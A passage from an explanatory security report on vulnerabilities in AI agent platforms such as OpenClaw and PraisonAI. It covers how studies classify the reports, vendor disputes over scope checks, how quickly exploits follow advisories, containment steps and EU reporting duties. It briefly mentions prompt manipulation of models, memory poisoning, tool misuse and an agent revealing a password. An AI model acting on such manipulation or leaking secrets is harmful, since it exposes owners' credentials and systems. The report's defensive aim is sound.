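The 35.3% is a share of labels, not of reports. Reddit posts received about two labels each (329 for 162 posts), while GitHub issues received about one (192 for 180). The posts make up 47% of the reports but account for 63% of the labels, so the less precise source has more influence on the result. The most common label in the access group is CWE-284, which MITRE discourages using. Akhond and colleagues chose broad labels where a post gave no technical detail. This is more honest than guessing but reveals little about which check was missing.

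The study treats the reports as concerns, without claiming that each is an exploitable vulnerability, and calls its counts lower bounds. To check for missed posts, the researchers read 200 that both models had rejected and found none that were relevant. With a sample of that size, up to 1.5% of the discarded posts could still be relevant (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). That would be about 350 of the nearly 24,000 discarded posts, more than twice as many as the study found.

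The two sets of figures can't be added together because one counts advisories by place and the other counts labels by type of mistake, so a missing scope check in the gateway would appear in both. A GitHub issue may also have led to one of the advisories. Totals also vary with the counting rule. Li and colleagues cite trackers with "100+" OpenClaw advisories by April, when the other study had 470. Radical Notion, a vulnerability tracker, lists 680 CVE records.

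Neither study's rates can be generalized to other platforms. OpenClaw connects to more than a dozen chat services and attracted an unusual number of researchers, so a platform with one web console would have a different distribution of vulnerabilities. The mistakes the studies list are still worth looking for elsewhere. PraisonAI and Paperclip have no comparable statistics, but their advisories describe many of the same mistakes.

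Other lists cover risks that CWE handles poorly. The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from a non-profit group that publishes security guidance, includes tool misuse and memory poisoning. AVID, a database of AI failures, has categories for how those failures appear. If an agent reveals a password in a conversation, the report might be given the CWE label for exposed information and the AVID category "information leak". The OWASP and AVID categories help a team plan its defences, but a developer repairing a missing scope check needs the CWE label.

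### Disputes over what counts as a vulnerability

All of this assumes that the developers accept the report. OpenClaw publishes a list of findings that it normally closes without action. The list includes messages that manipulate the model without getting past any access check, and reports that assume hostile users on one shared gateway. It also includes missing web protections on a gateway that only its own computer can reach, and complaints that a session key doesn't authenticate anyone.

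Such a list can reduce the number of invalid reports. The 470 advisories arrived at an average of about six a day, and the developers also had to read the reports they rejected. A researcher who assumes that OpenClaw keeps hostile customers separate from one another will find dozens of "flaws" in a product that doesn't claim to do so. Publishing the list also warns owners about protections they don't have, since they won't get an advisory or a scanner alert about anything on it.

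OpenClaw also publishes scopes, which complicates the assumption that every authenticated operator is trusted. Under that assumption, a caller with the write scope who changes the configuration has arguably crossed no boundary. The person who reported GHSA-vqvg-86cc-cg83 anticipated this objection and argued that the report was in scope and "not a request for a new boundary". OpenClaw's own documentation separated the write scope from the administrator scope, and similar commands already enforced the difference. The issue also didn't depend on hostile users sharing a gateway.

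This argument is convincing. An owner gives a script the write scope based on the documented list of what that scope permits. If the script can do more than that, the owner has taken a risk without knowing it, whether or not the script's author is trustworthy. The point is clearer when a token is stolen, because the owner never trusted the thief.

OpenClaw's developers have mostly acted on the same view. They fixed the chat-command flaws and published advisories for them. Corgea lists a severity of 8.8 for the later flaw, in which an inherited delivery route bypassed the scope checks. The advisory excludes HTTP routes where callers use the shared password, because OpenClaw documents those routes as giving full operator access. This exclusion is consistent, since OpenClaw never promised to limit those callers.

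A useful test is whether an owner who had read the documentation and set the control correctly would expect it to stop this caller. Scopes pass this test, but session keys don't. Named roles are less clear-cut. OpenClaw calls them "collaboration guardrails, not tenant isolation", but they also limit which scopes a person can have. A guest who gets past that limit has found a flaw, though it is fair to rate it as less severe because OpenClaw warns owners not to rely on roles against hostile users.

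### How quickly attackers respond

CVSS measures how severe a flaw is, not how soon somebody will exploit it. The flaw in PraisonAI's older server, for example, scored only 7.3. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the advisory appeared at 13:56 UTC on 11 May 2026. Three hours and 44 minutes later, the security company Sysdig saw a scanner request the exact vulnerable route on servers exposed to the internet.

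A team that reads new advisories every morning would have learned of the flaw the next day, while one that works through them in order of score might have taken weeks. In the preceding months, Sysdig (2026) had seen a growing number of flaws exploited within hours, including some in the AI tools Langflow and LMDeploy. It attributes the speed partly to attackers who use AI to study a fix and write an exploit within minutes.

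Missing authentication is especially easy to exploit because the attack may be an ordinary request without a token. When deciding what to fix first, it therefore helps more to know whether a stranger can reach the interface and whether the attack needs a credential than to know the score. A vulnerability scored 7.3 in a PraisonAI server on the public internet is more urgent than one scored 8.8 that only an existing client can exploit in an OpenClaw gateway on loopback.

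A flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy to enter CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. US federal civilian agencies must then act by a deadline. Daily Security Review's *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42271 Added to CISA KEV* reports that CISA listed an earlier LiteLLM flaw on 8 June 2026 and gave agencies until 22 June. Other organisations have no such duty, but many use the catalogue to set priorities. *Three-of-Seven CISA KEV Additions Now Target AI Infrastructure* (Callahan, 2026) reports that three of the seven flaws CISA added on 2 September affected AI infrastructure.

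A listing in the catalogue is a good reason to act at once, but the lack of one is weak evidence of safety. According to Radical Notion, the catalogue contains none of OpenClaw's CVEs. Attacks on personal assistants may go unnoticed because owners seldom keep good logs or report incidents. A flaw with only a GHSA number can't be listed.

### Containing the problem

An owner who learns of a serious flaw in an exposed platform can work in this order:

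1. Find every affected copy, including containers and test servers.
2. Stop the server or block access to it from other computers.
3. Save the logs, the configuration, and the lists of agents, devices and scheduled jobs.
4. Install the fixed version and confirm that it refuses the request described in the advisory.
5. Remove unfamiliar keys, devices and jobs, and replace any credentials an intruder could have read.
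6. Restore access.

Blocking strangers' access to the server comes before the upgrade because it takes a minute, while an upgrade may fail or need testing. Some owners delay upgrades for fear of breaking an agent that people rely on, and blocking access first gives them time to test the new version. Saving the records early matters because an upgrade or restart may delete them.

How much to replace depends on what the flaw let strangers do. On PraisonAI's older server, a stranger could only run the owner's workflow and read the results, so the owner can check whether those results contained secrets and look for unexplained charges from the model provider. If the flaw let strangers run commands, as Paperclip's did, the owner should treat the whole machine as compromised and rebuild it.

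daily.dev relays advice to stop using PraisonAI's older server altogether and to watch for the scanner's name, CVE-Detector/1.0. The name is useful for searching old logs. Blocking it would achieve little, since anyone can change the name their scanner sends.

### Reporting duties under EU law

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. The deadlines are:

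- an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation
- a fuller notification within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available

Manufacturers send these reports through a single platform to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must also inform affected users. Reports of severe incidents that affect a product's security have the same first two deadlines, and a final report is due a month after the notification. The reporting duty covers products already on the market, although most of the act's other requirements don't apply until December 2027.

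The duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious person has used the flaw on a system without its owner's permission, so a researcher's private report doesn't trigger it. When the flaw is a missing authentication check, a probe is hard to tell from an attack because both can be the same request. A scanner that gets back a list of a stranger's agents has already used the flaw. Sysdig observed the PraisonAI scans four months before the duty began, but a developer who read such a report today would have to decide within a day whether the duty applies.

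How the act applies to open-source projects depends on who is behind them:

| Who | Duty to report exploited vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| A volunteer who contributes code without making money from it | None |
| A foundation or similar body that gives sustained support to software meant for commercial use (a "steward") | Yes, as far as it takes part in development, but without fines |
| A company that supplies the software as part of its business, even free of charge | Yes |
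| A company that builds the software into its own product | Yes, for that product |
| Someone who only runs the platform | None under this act |

OpenClaw may fall in the second row. Li and colleagues report that the project announced a foundation in February 2026, after its founder joined OpenAI. Whether the foundation is a steward depends on its legal form and what it does for the project. Either way, a company that sells a product containing OpenClaw to customers in the EU has its own reporting duty, which it can't leave to the foundation.

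Critics of the 24-hour rule worry that it gives governments a collection of unfixed flaws that would be valuable to spies and thieves. The act lets the authority that first receives a report delay passing it on for security reasons, and the early warning needs little technical detail. The risk remains, but the only flaws that must be reported are those attackers have already used.

For a small project, the main practical difficulty is having somebody available. A 24-hour deadline that starts on a Saturday is hard for three developers working in their spare time, so the act exempts small companies from fines for missing the early warning. Small projects can still prepare by deciding who reads the security mailbox, who may publish an advisory and which national team receives the report.
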